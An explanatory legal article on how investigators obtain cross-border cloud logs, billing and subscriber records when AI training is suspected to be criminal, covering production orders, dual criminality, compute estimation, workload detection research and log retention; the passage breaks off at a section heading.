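# Cross-border access to cloud logs and customer identity records when AI development is suspected to be criminal

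## How evidence of an AI training run comes to lie in another country

Cross-border access to electronic evidence is the branch of criminal procedure that applies when investigators in one country need digital records that a company holds in another. When the suspected crime is training an AI model, that company is usually a compute provider, which rents out computing power, including the chips used to train models. Its records can show who rented the machines, how many and for how long. The rules grew out of cases about e-mail accounts, drugs and fraud. Very little case law concerns AI, so applying the rules to a training run (the computation that produces a model) means arguing from those older cases.

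In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice held, in *The Case of the SS "Lotus"*, that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. The court added that this does not stop a state from hearing cases at home about acts abroad. France could therefore make it a crime for a French company to train a certain model anywhere in the world, and a French court could try the company, but French police still could not enter a data centre in Malaysia and copy the disks. Article 5 of the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, whose text the Council of the European Union circulated in 2025, likewise gives no state the right to perform functions on another state's territory that the other state reserves for its own authorities.

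Cloud computing makes this old limit an everyday obstacle. A customer in France can rent chips from a reseller in Singapore, which gets them from an American company that keeps them in Malaysia. In *Remarks of Deputy Assistant Attorney General Richard W. Downing*, Downing (2023), of the US Justice Department, described the general pattern, in which companies have customers, offices and storage in many countries and receive orders under one country's law that another country's law forbids them to obey. The official EU summary, EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*, gives an estimate that electronic evidence matters in 85 percent of criminal investigations in the EU, and adds that the data are often outside the country of the offence.

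### Why training leaves records with a company

Training an advanced AI model takes far more hardware than writing a computer virus, which one person can do alone on a laptop. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers train such models in data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, and that many developers rent this capacity because the data centres cost so much to build. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the best-funded developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' hardware.

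A few companies own most of the chips, which makes it easier for an investigator to work out whom to ask. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Dozens of smaller AI clouds hold part of the rest.

An owner's nationality is a poor guide to where its machines are. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) cites estimates that roughly half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States, and notes that providers do not publish a precise breakdown by country. American cloud companies often build abroad, and Chinese companies can rent from clouds outside China, as Epoch AI points out. Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller clouds and rents it out again to its own customers. In such cases, one firm may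 know the customer while another runs the machines, so each holds only part of the records.

Providers keep technical data to bill customers, manage capacity and check that they have delivered the service they promised. Heim and colleagues judge that this data would probably let a provider tell whether a customer is training a large model or only running one, and how much computing power the work used. The provider cannot establish finer details, such as what the customer trained the model on, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

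A developer that owns its data centre keeps its own logs, so the evidence lies with the suspect, who may have reason to delete it. Other developers may divide a run between rented sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes methods that need much less communication between chips, which makes it easier to divide a run between distant sites. Only a year earlier, Heim and colleagues wrote that large-scale training needs chips in one place. The newer methods do not reduce the number of chips a run needs, so a developer who divides a run between rented sites leaves records with more companies, quite possibly in more countries, and no single company has records of the whole run.

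### Three kinds of data

Most legal systems sort a provider's records into classes and set a different standard of approval for each.

*Subscriber data* are records of who a customer is and how they pay. For a training run, that means the name of the company that opened the account, its address, the bank card on file and the date the contract began.

*Usage logs* record what the account did: an engineer logged in at 08:55, started 512 machines with eight chips each, ran them for 30 days and moved 40 terabytes out at the end. Many laws class part of this as "traffic data".

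*Content data* are whatever the customer stores or sends. In an AI training run, these are the training code, the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model).

The law gives the most protection to content, such as correspondence, photographs or a manuscript, because content exposes the most about a person. A name and a billing address reveal little, so the Council of Europe's *T-CY Guidance Note #10* (2017) treats access to subscriber information as a lesser interference with rights than access to traffic or content data. Logs fall in between, since they can yield a detailed profile of someone's contacts and movements. In AI cases, access to content also carries a commercial risk, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

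The EU's Regulation 2023/1543 on electronic evidence (European Union, 2023) uses this ranking to determine who must approve a demand. The US Stored Communications Act does the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains.

| Kind of data | EU production order | US investigators, in general |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber data | A public prosecutor may approve it | A subpoena, without a judge |
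| Usage logs | A judge must approve it, unless the only aim is to identify the user | A court order that rests on specific facts |
| Content data | A judge must approve it | A warrant, on probable cause |

The US column has a gap that could matter for AI. The statute's text lets investigators obtain content with less than a warrant if they notify the customer and the company holds the content solely to provide storage or computer processing. That might well cover data on rented training machines. Downing stressed that the US Constitution requires a warrant for the content of communications, but model weights are not obviously communications.

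The boundaries between the classes are also less firm than the table suggests, and an investigator can sometimes use this. The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, counts "billing and payment information" as subscriber information. An invoice for 4,096 chips over 30 days arguably belongs in that class, although it shows the size of the rental, which the investigator would otherwise look for in the logs.

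Under the EU regulation, an IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet, follows the rules for subscriber data when the authorities want it only to identify a user, and the rules for traffic data when they want it for anything more.

Machine logs do not fit the older definitions well. The UN convention defines traffic data as data about a communication, such as its origin, destination, time and size. A log entry showing that a chip was busy from Monday to Friday does not clearly concern a communication. The European Union's wider definition covers data that a provider's systems generate and that give context about a service, so the same entry fits fairly easily. A log may therefore count as traffic data in one country while its status is disputed in another.

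### Where the data are and who controls them

Cloud records are often stored in a different place from the company that controls them and can decide to hand them over, whereas paper files are usually kept where their controller is. A cloud provider may also move data between countries without its customer's knowledge.

Lawmakers have increasingly based their rules on who controls the data. Article 18 of the Budapest Convention requires each member state to let its authorities issue production orders, which compel anyone on its territory to hand over data in their "possession or control", wherever it is stored. No member may opt out of the article, according to Eurojust's *Production orders under Article 18 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2024). The Council of Europe reads the treaty's explanatory report as limiting what counts as control. A person controls remote data if they can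 freely decide whether to produce it, but the technical ability to reach it over a network is not necessarily enough.

American law reached the same position in 2018. Five years earlier, investigators in a drug case had obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's e-mails. Microsoft produced the account records, which it kept in the United States, but refused to hand over the messages, which it kept in Dublin, although its staff could have retrieved them from the United States. As the Congressional Research Service recounts, an appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. Congress reversed the outcome with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce what is in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

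An investigator who wants records from abroad has three ways to get them. She can ask the other state to obtain them under its own law, which is called mutual legal assistance (MLA). A treaty that obliges states to give this help is a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT). She can also send an order directly to the foreign provider, which works best when the states involved have agreed to it, as EU members have with one another and the United States has with a few partners under the CLOUD Act. Or she can order a local branch or subsidiary to produce records the company controls elsewhere. The first way respects the other state's sovereignty most, but it is slow. The third needs no foreign official, but it depends entirely on what a court accepts as control.

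A court can order a cloud provider to hand over data stored in other countries, as a Canadian case shows. Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty* reports that in April 2024 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police issued an order for customer data linked to four IP addresses on the French provider OVHcloud's servers in France, the United Kingdom and Australia. The investigation concerned national security, not AI training. OVHcloud's Canadian subsidiary objected that its parent held the data. The parent objected that it did not operate in Canada and that a French blocking law barred it from giving data to foreign authorities except by an approved route. France offered to speed up a treaty request, but an Ontario judge upheld the order against both companies. The judge reasoned that the subsidiary had enough control because it had helped the police with foreign data before and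 was able to preserve the data, and that the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada.

*What digital sovereignty?* (2025), by a Canadian privacy lawyer, disputes this reasoning. It argues that the subsidiary had been able to help before because its parent let it, and that being allowed to use a parent's tools does not amount to controlling them. This seems right about control, since a subsidiary cannot instruct its parent, and it agrees with the limit in the treaty's explanatory report. The judge's other ground was that a foreign company with enough business in Canada itself falls under Canadian jurisdiction. That ground is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on the subsidiary, but it leaves open how Canada would enforce such an order in France. As of December 2025, an appeal was under way.

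### An invented case

Suppose France made it a crime to train a model without a licence if the training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Both this law and the case based on it here are invented.

An investigator in Paris suspects that a company has broken this law by splitting one training run over three providers. Each supplied 4,096 chips for the same 30 days:

- a US provider, whose servers for this job stood in Malaysia;
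- a reseller in Singapore, which rents out chips that other companies own;
- a provider in another EU member state.

The set-up is plausible enough. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists commercial AI computing capacity in Singapore and announced capacity in Malaysia. Rentals of this size would not stand out either. If all 12,288 chips were Nvidia H100s, together they would equal about 0.7 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

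The US provider's machines were in Malaysia, but the company in the United States probably controls the account records and logs, so a request to Malaysia may go to the wrong country. If the provider also has a French subsidiary, the investigator could try a domestic order, but would then face the question raised in the OVHcloud dispute.

If a customer bought computing time through a reseller in Singapore, the reseller should know who paid. It may not have detailed logs, because another company ran the machines. That company's records list the reseller as the customer, so an investigator may need both sets of records to link a person to the computation. The second company could be in any country. Singapore's willingness to help may also depend on dual criminality, meaning whether the conduct would be a crime there too.

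The provider in the other EU state is the easiest of the three to get evidence from, because EU law lets a French authority send it an order directly.

She needs records from all three providers, including those whose records are harder to get. If the chips were H100s working at about 40 percent of their rated speed, the three shares add up to a little over the threshold of 10^25 operations, but any two fall below it. Without one provider's records, she could not show that anyone had crossed the threshold.

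## When AI development is a crime, and when two countries must agree that it is

Few real investigators have a law like the one in the invented case, which makes the training run itself a crime. Most AI development breaks no law, and some violations can lead only to a fine from a regulator. Most of the legal tools for obtaining a foreign provider's records are part of criminal procedure, so before requesting records, an investigator has to know whether she has a criminal case at home and often also whether the other country would treat the conduct as a crime.

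For this purpose, AI development falls into four groups: conduct that is already a crime, breaches that bring only civil or administrative penalties, conduct that lawmakers have proposed to criminalize, and lawful development.

### Crimes under existing law

Existing crimes that can apply to AI development mostly concern how someone got the chips, whose secrets they took, or what they built the model to do, and the size of the training run hardly matters to any of them.

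The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an export-control indictment of three men who allegedly conspired to sell billions of dollars' worth of servers containing restricted chips to buyers in China. Prosecutors allege that the men used false documents and a pass-through company, and set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors. The offence is diverting the hardware, so prosecutors do not have to show that anyone trained a model on it.

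These laws are harder to apply to renting out chips, because the hardware doesn't move. In May 2025 guidance, the US Commerce Department warned that a provider may need a licence if it knows that a customer based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, will train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Such a case would depend on what the provider knew about its customer, so identity records would matter more than the number of chips.

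US law also punishes the theft of trade secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, over his copying of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal cloud account. In such cases the account's logs can be evidence of the theft, whether or not the thief trained a model.

The United Kingdom has gone further and banned building AI models to create sexual abuse images of children. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use in creating such images. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so it could cover a file of model weights or a website that runs the model for paying users.

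The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that, before this offence, child sexual abuse images were illegal but the models that offenders had tuned to produce them were not. Offenders take an ordinary image model and train it further on abuse images, or on pictures of one child, and some sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, came across one web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

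The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", but the statute contains no explicit exemption for them. The assurance rests on the phrase "made or adapted for use for", because a general image model that some users misuse was not made for that use. This is probably the right reading, but the defence of not knowing what the thing was covers possession and supply, not making it.

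The offence also covers what British companies do abroad, so a London firm that tunes such a model on rented machines overseas would commit it. A provider that unknowingly stores the file for a customer is not liable if it promptly removes the file or disables access to it once it knows. An investigator would much prefer disabling access, because removal could destroy the evidence.

The offence was not yet in force in the summer of 2026. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that the Act received Royal Assent on 29 April and that only some provisions took effect on 29 June. An official copy of the Act dated 25 August still marked section 72 as prospective, meaning not in force. Until that section takes effect, police have to base a case on the images.

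The same Act contains separate offences covering "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images of real people. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) announced guidance for police on these offences in October.

### Breaches that lead to a fine

The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the invented French law. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and keep technical documents that include how much computing power the training used. The developer does not need permission to start, and failing to notify the Commission can lead to a fine but not to prison.

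The Commission can demand these documents from the developer, but the Act does not require a cloud provider that only rented out the machines to hand over its logs. This hardly matters if the developer is honest, because the developer's own documents show the size of the run. If the Commission suspects that those documents are false, it has much less to check them against without the provider's logs.

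Some American proposals would also regulate training without requiring a licence for it. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July draft, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers would have to publish their methods for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year. The draft would license a class of independent verifiers, but not training runs. Its count of operations includes fine-tuning as well as the original run, so anyone checking whether a model is covered might need logs from several jobs, perhaps at several providers.

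Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes another bill, which would impose a fine of at least $1 million for each day a violation continues. The bill went to a Senate committee in September 2025. A fine of that size would frighten most companies, but if it is a civil penalty, it would be less useful than a minor criminal offense to an investigator who needs foreign records.

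### Proposed crimes

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would impose prison terms, which the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

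The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Under those rules, companies would submit plans before developing a model and obtain approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill did not yet have a number when its sponsors unveiled it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

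Cloud records would be more useful for proving violations of the pause than violations of the ban. The ban depends on what a system can do, which usage logs do not show, so prosecutors would need to test the model or find someone who had tested it. If the department defined "advanced" by computing power, logs and invoices could provide much of the evidence needed to prove a violation of the pause.

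Tennessee came closer to having a training crime, at least in that its bill became law. As introduced, the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 1455 / Senate Bill 1493* (2026) would have added a part on AI to the state's criminal code. According to the National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026), that text would have made it a Class A felony to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide or homicide, but also to train it to provide emotional support, act as a companion or simulate a human being. The article objected that every major chatbot simulates human conversation, and that the developer of a base model rarely controls how others adapt it.

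Tennessee lawmakers removed the felony for training companion chatbots from SB 1493 before it became law. FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* records that the governor signed the bill on 22 May 2026, by which time it required only that a state commission study AI and report by 31 January 2027. Anyone who looks up the bill by number and sees that it became law could easily assume, wrongly, that the felony is in force.

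All other AI development is lawful. An American company needs no licence from the US government to rent 12,288 chips for a month and train a model that writes software. The company may break its provider's terms of service, for example by reselling access, but breach of contract is not normally a crime.

The penalties differ widely, and the bills are much harsher than the British statute.

| Group | Conduct | Law or bill | Heaviest penalty |
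|---|---|---|---|
| Crime now | Exporting restricted chips without a licence | US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | 20 years in prison per violation |
| Crime now | Stealing trade secrets about AI | US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 | 10 years, or 15 if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign state |
| Crime once in force | Making an abuse-image model | *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, section 72 | 5 years |
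| Fine only | Breaking the duties on general-purpose models | EU AI Act | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Proposed crime | Developing superintelligence, or evading the pause | Bill by Sanders and Casar | 20 years |
| Proposed crime, since dropped | Training certain chatbots | Tennessee bill as introduced | 60 years, the top of the range for a Class A felony |
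| Lawful | Training a large model for an ordinary purpose | No US licensing law | None |

### Why the group decides the route

The duty to help under an MLAT is tied to criminal cases. The 2003 agreement on mutual legal assistance between the EU and the United States extends that duty to requests from an administrative authority, such as a financial regulator, that is investigating with a view to prosecution or to referring the case to prosecutors. An authority that expects neither cannot get help under the agreement.

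Suppose the European Commission learns that a developer trained a model using more than 10^25 operations and never notified it. The developer faces at most a fine under the AI Act, so the Commission could not use that agreement to get logs from an American cloud provider. It could question the developer or ask the provider to help voluntarily. A French prosecutor enforcing the invented licensing law could send a formal request about the same training run.

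Even if the conduct is a crime, the investigator may not be able to use several of the faster instruments, which are available only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three or four years. The threshold applies to the maximum set in the statute, however light a sentence the suspect is likely to get. The British offence, with a maximum of five years, should generally qualify. If the invented French law carried a maximum of two years, the investigator could not use those instruments, however strong her evidence.

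This could tempt a regulator that cannot reach the logs to ask the police to open a fraud case so that it can use the records they obtain to impose a fine. Assistance treaties commonly limit the use of evidence to the case named in the request and closely related matters, unless the sending state consents to other uses. Investigating fraud is still proper when there are real grounds to suspect it.

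Investigators may also not know at the start which group a case belongs to. A bank of rented chips running at full load for a month looks much the same whether the customer is training a lawful coding assistant or a model for a foreign army's intelligence service. The facts that would make the training a crime may be in records that investigators can obtain only through a criminal case. Prosecutors face this problem in many kinds of case and usually start with evidence already available in their own country, such as a former employee's statement, bank transfers or messages on a seized phone.

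### What dual criminality compares

Where the Budapest Convention lets a member insist on dual criminality, the condition is met if the conduct underlying the offence is also a crime under that member's law, even if the two countries categorise or name the offence differently. The UN convention on cybercrime uses almost the same wording.

In practice, an official in the requested state asks whether anyone could be prosecuted if the facts in the request had happened there. Two court cases that depended on this question show how it works, although neither involved AI or a request for evidence.

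In *Grundza* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a Slovak man whom Czech courts had sentenced partly for breaking a Czech driving ban. Defying an official decision is also a crime in Slovakia, but a Slovak court doubted that this covered decisions by Czech officials. The Court of Justice said the test was whether the same facts would be a crime if they had occurred in Slovakia. A state can therefore find dual criminality in the breach of a foreign permit or ban, as long as it punishes breaches of its own.

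In the extradition case *Norris v United States* (2008), American prosecutors accused a British executive of fixing prices and obstructing the investigation. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, considered whether the alleged conduct itself would have been a crime in Britain, setting aside mere background in the request. It held that price-fixing alone had not been a crime there at the time. Obstruction was a crime, and Britain extradited him on those charges in 2010. A request can therefore succeed for obstruction even when it fails for the conduct that the foreign prosecutor cares most about.

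Treaties differ on when they require dual criminality. The European convention on mutual assistance of 1959 lets a state reserve the right to require it for searches and seizures of property, so a request to interview a willing witness can go ahead without it. The 1973 treaty between the United States and Switzerland requires it for compulsory measures. The treaty between the United States and Canada obliges each country to help whether or not the conduct would be an offence under its own law. A production order is compulsory but not quite a search, so an investigator needs to read the particular treaty to see whether the requirement applies.

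### Three requests

The first case is a British request to the United States, made after section 72 comes into force, for the records of someone who tuned an abuse-image model on rented chips. US federal law appears to have no equivalent offence of making the model. A House bill, the Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act, would prohibit images produced with AI, and as of 16 June Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed it only as introduced. But if the suspect trained the model on real abuse images, he possessed those images, which is a serious crime in both countries. The request should therefore satisfy any dual criminality requirement, as long as it describes the training data as well as the model.

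The case would be harder if the suspect had trained the model only on ordinary photographs of a child he knew, and police caught him before he produced any images. The British offence could already be complete, but it is far from clear which American offence the same facts would match. Such cases must be a small share of the total, since people who build such a model generally use it.

The United States may ask Singapore for records about a server sent to China without an American licence. The shipment breaks an American export rule, but Singapore has no general duty to enforce other countries' export rules. On the reasoning in *Grundza*, dual criminality would be met if Singapore punishes the export of the same item without its own permit. If Singapore lets the item leave freely, the shipment alone is not a crime there.

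But people who divert chips usually lie about it. The false documents and dummy servers that the Department of Justice alleges in the March indictment would look like fraud almost anywhere. Singapore itself charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers would end up. A request based on the lies has a better chance of success than one based on the missing licence, but it calls for different records. Order forms and the customer's declarations about who would use the machines matter more than records of what the machines did.

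The hypothetical French case is the weakest of the three. Without the French licence requirement, the facts are only that a company rented computers and used them. If the investigator asks a state that insists on dual criminality and has no training offence, she should expect a refusal. She might do better with the United States, because many American treaties do not make dual criminality a general condition. She may be unable to get the reseller's records from Singapore unless she has also found something like a false identity or forged company papers.

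The problem would remain even if other countries passed similar laws. Suppose the United States made unlicensed training a crime above 10^26 operations, the threshold in the *FRONTIER Act* draft. The invented run, at a little over 10^25, would be a crime in France but lawful in the United States, even though both countries called the offence "unlicensed training". To help one another with this kind of offence, countries need similar thresholds and ways of counting operations, as well as similar laws.

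### Whether to keep the condition

The case for dual criminality is that a state should not use force on behalf of a law it would not accept at home. When a court orders a company to hand over a customer's records at another country's request, its own country's police and judges enforce the order, and the customer may go to prison as a result. For example, had Tennessee's original bill passed unchanged, a prosecutor in Nashville could have asked for a French provider's records about a start-up that trained a chatbot to comfort lonely people. France would have had good reason to refuse. If another government made it a crime to train a model that criticises its leaders, refusing its request would protect political speech.

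Dual criminality also gives some protection against commercial spying. Records of who rents how much computing power contain valuable information about a rival's plans, and a government could invent a training offence to get them. A government could still allege fraud instead, but it would have to describe conduct that is also a crime in the other state.

The case for relaxing the dual criminality requirement is strongest when the investigator wants only the customer's identity. Identity records are the least intrusive kind, and the investigator may need them to determine whether there was a crime, because an export offence can depend on who controls the account. If she has to prove dual criminality before she can get the customer's name, she may therefore be unable to do so.

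The European Investigation Order offers a precedent within the EU. An authority in one member state uses it to have another state collect evidence. The second state can refuse many measures if the conduct is not a crime there, but it cannot refuse on that ground to identify the holder of a particular phone number or IP address. Similarly, the Budapest Convention generally does not require dual criminality for preserving data, although members can reserve a right to refuse in some cases.

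A customer's name is sometimes the most dangerous information a provider holds. A government hunting an anonymous critic does not need the contents of his account once it knows where he lives. This is a serious reason to keep the condition for private individuals. It is a much weaker reason to keep it for a company that rents thousands of chips, because the company's name is often already in a public register, though the provider's records may still reveal an owner who has good reason to stay hidden.

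The effect of a relaxed rule also depends on what "identity records" include. If the rule borrowed the Budapest Convention's broad definition of subscriber information, it could cover the invoice for 4,096 chips as well as the customer's name. That would help the French investigator a great deal, because the invoices from her three providers might provide most of the proof of the run's size. But a state that had agreed only to identify the customer would then, in effect, have helped to prove an offence it does not recognise. A state worried about this could limit the exception to names, addresses and ownership, and still require dual criminality for anything that shows how much computing power the customer bought.

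## Cloud logs: what they show, how long they last and how they are preserved

An investigator who wants to know how much computing power a customer bought should start with the billing data. Heim and colleagues assessed how easily a customer could falsify each kind of record that compute providers collect. Customers can fake much of what they tell a provider about themselves, but they can hardly alter the billing data, which cover the hardware they requested and the hours they used it. The provider measures these itself because its income depends on them.

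Invoices are better evidence of use for on-demand machines than for reserved ones. Providers charge for on-demand machines by the second or hour, so the invoice closely matches the actual rental. Customers can also reserve machines for days or months. An invoice for a 30-day reservation of 4,096 chips shows that the customer could have used them throughout that period, but not whether they did.

Administrative logs fill part of this gap by recording what people did with the account, such as creating, changing and deleting machines or adding users. In the invented case, they would show when an engineer started and deleted the 512 eight-chip machines at each provider, but not what program the machines ran.

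Login records help tie a person to the account. They can include the IP address and time of each login, the type of device and its language setting. An IP address that belongs to the suspect's office is good evidence that someone there used the account, but it does not identify that person. Customers can also disguise their IP addresses, so a login from an unfamiliar address does not rule out a suspect.

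Providers also measure how much data enters and leaves a cluster, the group of linked machines that works on a job. These measurements matter most when a developer splits a training run between sites. If three clusters at different providers are training one model, they have to exchange updates, so each provider's records should show repeated transfers to and from the others. Without evidence of these transfers, the defence could argue that the customer trained three smaller, legal models. Within a single site, records of how the provider connected the machines can show whether they were able to share a job, since that requires them to communicate.

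Finally, providers monitor power consumption and the traffic between machines to keep the service running, and some record how hard each chip is working. These records can show that the machines were busy all month. An investigator who wants the customer's code or training data has to request the content itself.

### Estimating the number of operations

The French law in the invented case applies above 10^25 operations, and no invoice contains that figure. The investigator has to estimate it:

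operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations per second that the chip can perform, and utilisation is the share of that speed that the job achieved. Each of the three providers supplied 4,096 chips for 30 days, which is 2,592,000 seconds. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. With a utilisation of 40 percent, one provider's share is

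4,096 × 2,592,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 4.2 × 10^24

That is less than half the threshold. Two providers' shares come to about 8.5 × 10^24, which is still below it, and all three come to about 1.27 × 10^25, which is above it. Investigators therefore have to wait for the slowest provider to answer, even if the one in the other EU state replies within days.

The bill shows the number of chips and the rental time, and the manufacturer publishes the chips' peak speed. Utilisation is the least certain figure, and a modest change in it alters the outcome.

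| Utilisation | One provider | Two providers | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 3.2 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| 40 percent | 4.2 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^24 | 1.27 × 10^25 |
| 50 percent | 5.3 × 10^24 | 1.06 × 10^25 | 1.59 × 10^25 |

The customer has committed no crime at 30 percent, but at 50 percent the investigator could prove her case without one of the providers. The total crosses the threshold at a little over 31 percent, and Heim and colleagues use 34 percent in an example, so the margin for error is small.

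Better evidence of utilisation may exist. Counters in the chips measure how much work the chips do, and a provider may have saved the readings. The developer's own training records would be better still, but they are content, and access to content requires a higher level of approval.

The word "utilisation" can mislead. Standard monitoring tools for Nvidia chips report the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all, and a chip can be busy nearly all the time while reaching only 40 percent of its peak speed. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the demands that AI puts on power networks, mentions utilisation approaching 80 percent during training, which is probably closer to the share of time in use than to the share of peak speed. A prosecutor who put 80 percent into the formula instead of 40 would double the estimate, and a competent defence expert would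 notice the error.

Peak speed is another possible source of error, because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the bill does not show which the developer used. The calculation above assumes 16-bit numbers.

Even a careful estimate of rented computing power gives only an upper limit on how much went into any one model. Heim and colleagues describe this computing power as a budget, which the customer can use for one large training run, several small ones or running a finished model. Some of it may go on tests and failed attempts. Billing records are therefore especially useful for ruling customers out. A customer who rented only 100 H100s for a month cannot have come near 10^25 operations.

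### Telling training from other work

The investigator also has to show that the customer used the computing power for training. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that providers can track each customer's use of computing power through standard billing, but billing measures the amount of work, not its purpose.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought that billing data could still give a rough indication of whether a customer was training a large model. A customer who had rented tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network was much more likely than others to be doing so, and the length of the rental would show whether a training run of a given size was possible. They treated this as a reason to investigate further. Such billing data is a weaker indication today because running finished models also takes a great deal of computing power.

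Technical data are more useful. Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to show steady chip use, regular traffic patterns between machines and little traffic with the outside world. In six interviews, providers told them that they often already collected such data. By then, software could recognise ten AI model designs with 95 percent accuracy in a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Heim and colleagues doubted that such results would hold in commercial data centres, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few hardware set-ups. They also thought that a 5 percent error rate might be too high for reporting customers to a regulator.

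Results have improved since then. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine chip models, the software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other jobs. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest jobs, which included training the researchers had disguised as other work.

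The software detected at least 99.6 percent of jobs that used several chips at once. That is encouraging for large training runs, although the biggest test machines had eight chips, not 4,096. A provider could save such readings routinely, but if it did not save them during the run, nobody can recreate them afterwards.

Power measurements alone can also identify training, but most providers are unlikely to have stored the necessary readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a probe to a single Nvidia H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. They could distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy.

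Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to detect training from a whole facility's power consumption. During training, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so consumption rises and falls in a rhythm. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. They had no measurements from a real data centre, and they acknowledge that other computing work with a similar rhythm can trigger an alarm.

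The method needs at least two power readings a second. If a provider has kept only one reading per minute, the records will not show the rhythm. A meter for the whole building also cannot show which customer was responsible, unless one customer's job uses most of the site's power, as it did in the simulations.

Errors matter less in a criminal investigation than they would if a provider screened everyone, because an investigator usually has other reasons to suspect a customer and the technical data only have to support that suspicion. If a provider screened 1,000 customers who were not training anything, a false-alarm rate of 3 percent would flag about 30. But none of these methods shows that machines at three providers were training the same model, so an investigator would need the network records or a witness to establish that.

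*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that software can currently distinguish training from inference, but warns that their patterns may grow more alike. If they do, a law that depends on how much computing went into training would be harder to enforce from logs.

### How long the logs last

Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives customers a record of the past 90 days of administrative events, such as the creation or deletion of machines. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, this record is on by default and customers cannot change it. AWS keeps a separate record for each region, its term for a geographical group of data centres. If the machines were in Malaysia, a request that covers only AWS's American regions could miss the relevant events.

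A longer record exists only if the customer sets one up, as AWS's *How CloudTrail works* explains. Careful companies often do this for their own security, but a company that expects a police investigation has a reason not to. When customers keep a longer record in their own storage, investigators may face an extra legal hurdle, because a file that a customer stores is arguably content, even if it consists of logs.

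Google Cloud keeps its main administrative and login logs for 400 days, and customers cannot shorten that period or delete the logs. Other log entries go into a separate store that the 400-day rule does not cover. The administrative record of an engineer starting machines therefore lasts more than a year at Google, compared with about three months at the other company.

These periods apply to logs that customers can see. A provider may keep its own copies for longer, and it usually has to keep invoices for years for tax purposes. Heim and colleagues found that providers keep records for as long as regulations or their own business needs require, so an investigator has no fixed date to plan around. She should assume that the detailed logs will be deleted before the invoices.

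### How to stop the deletion

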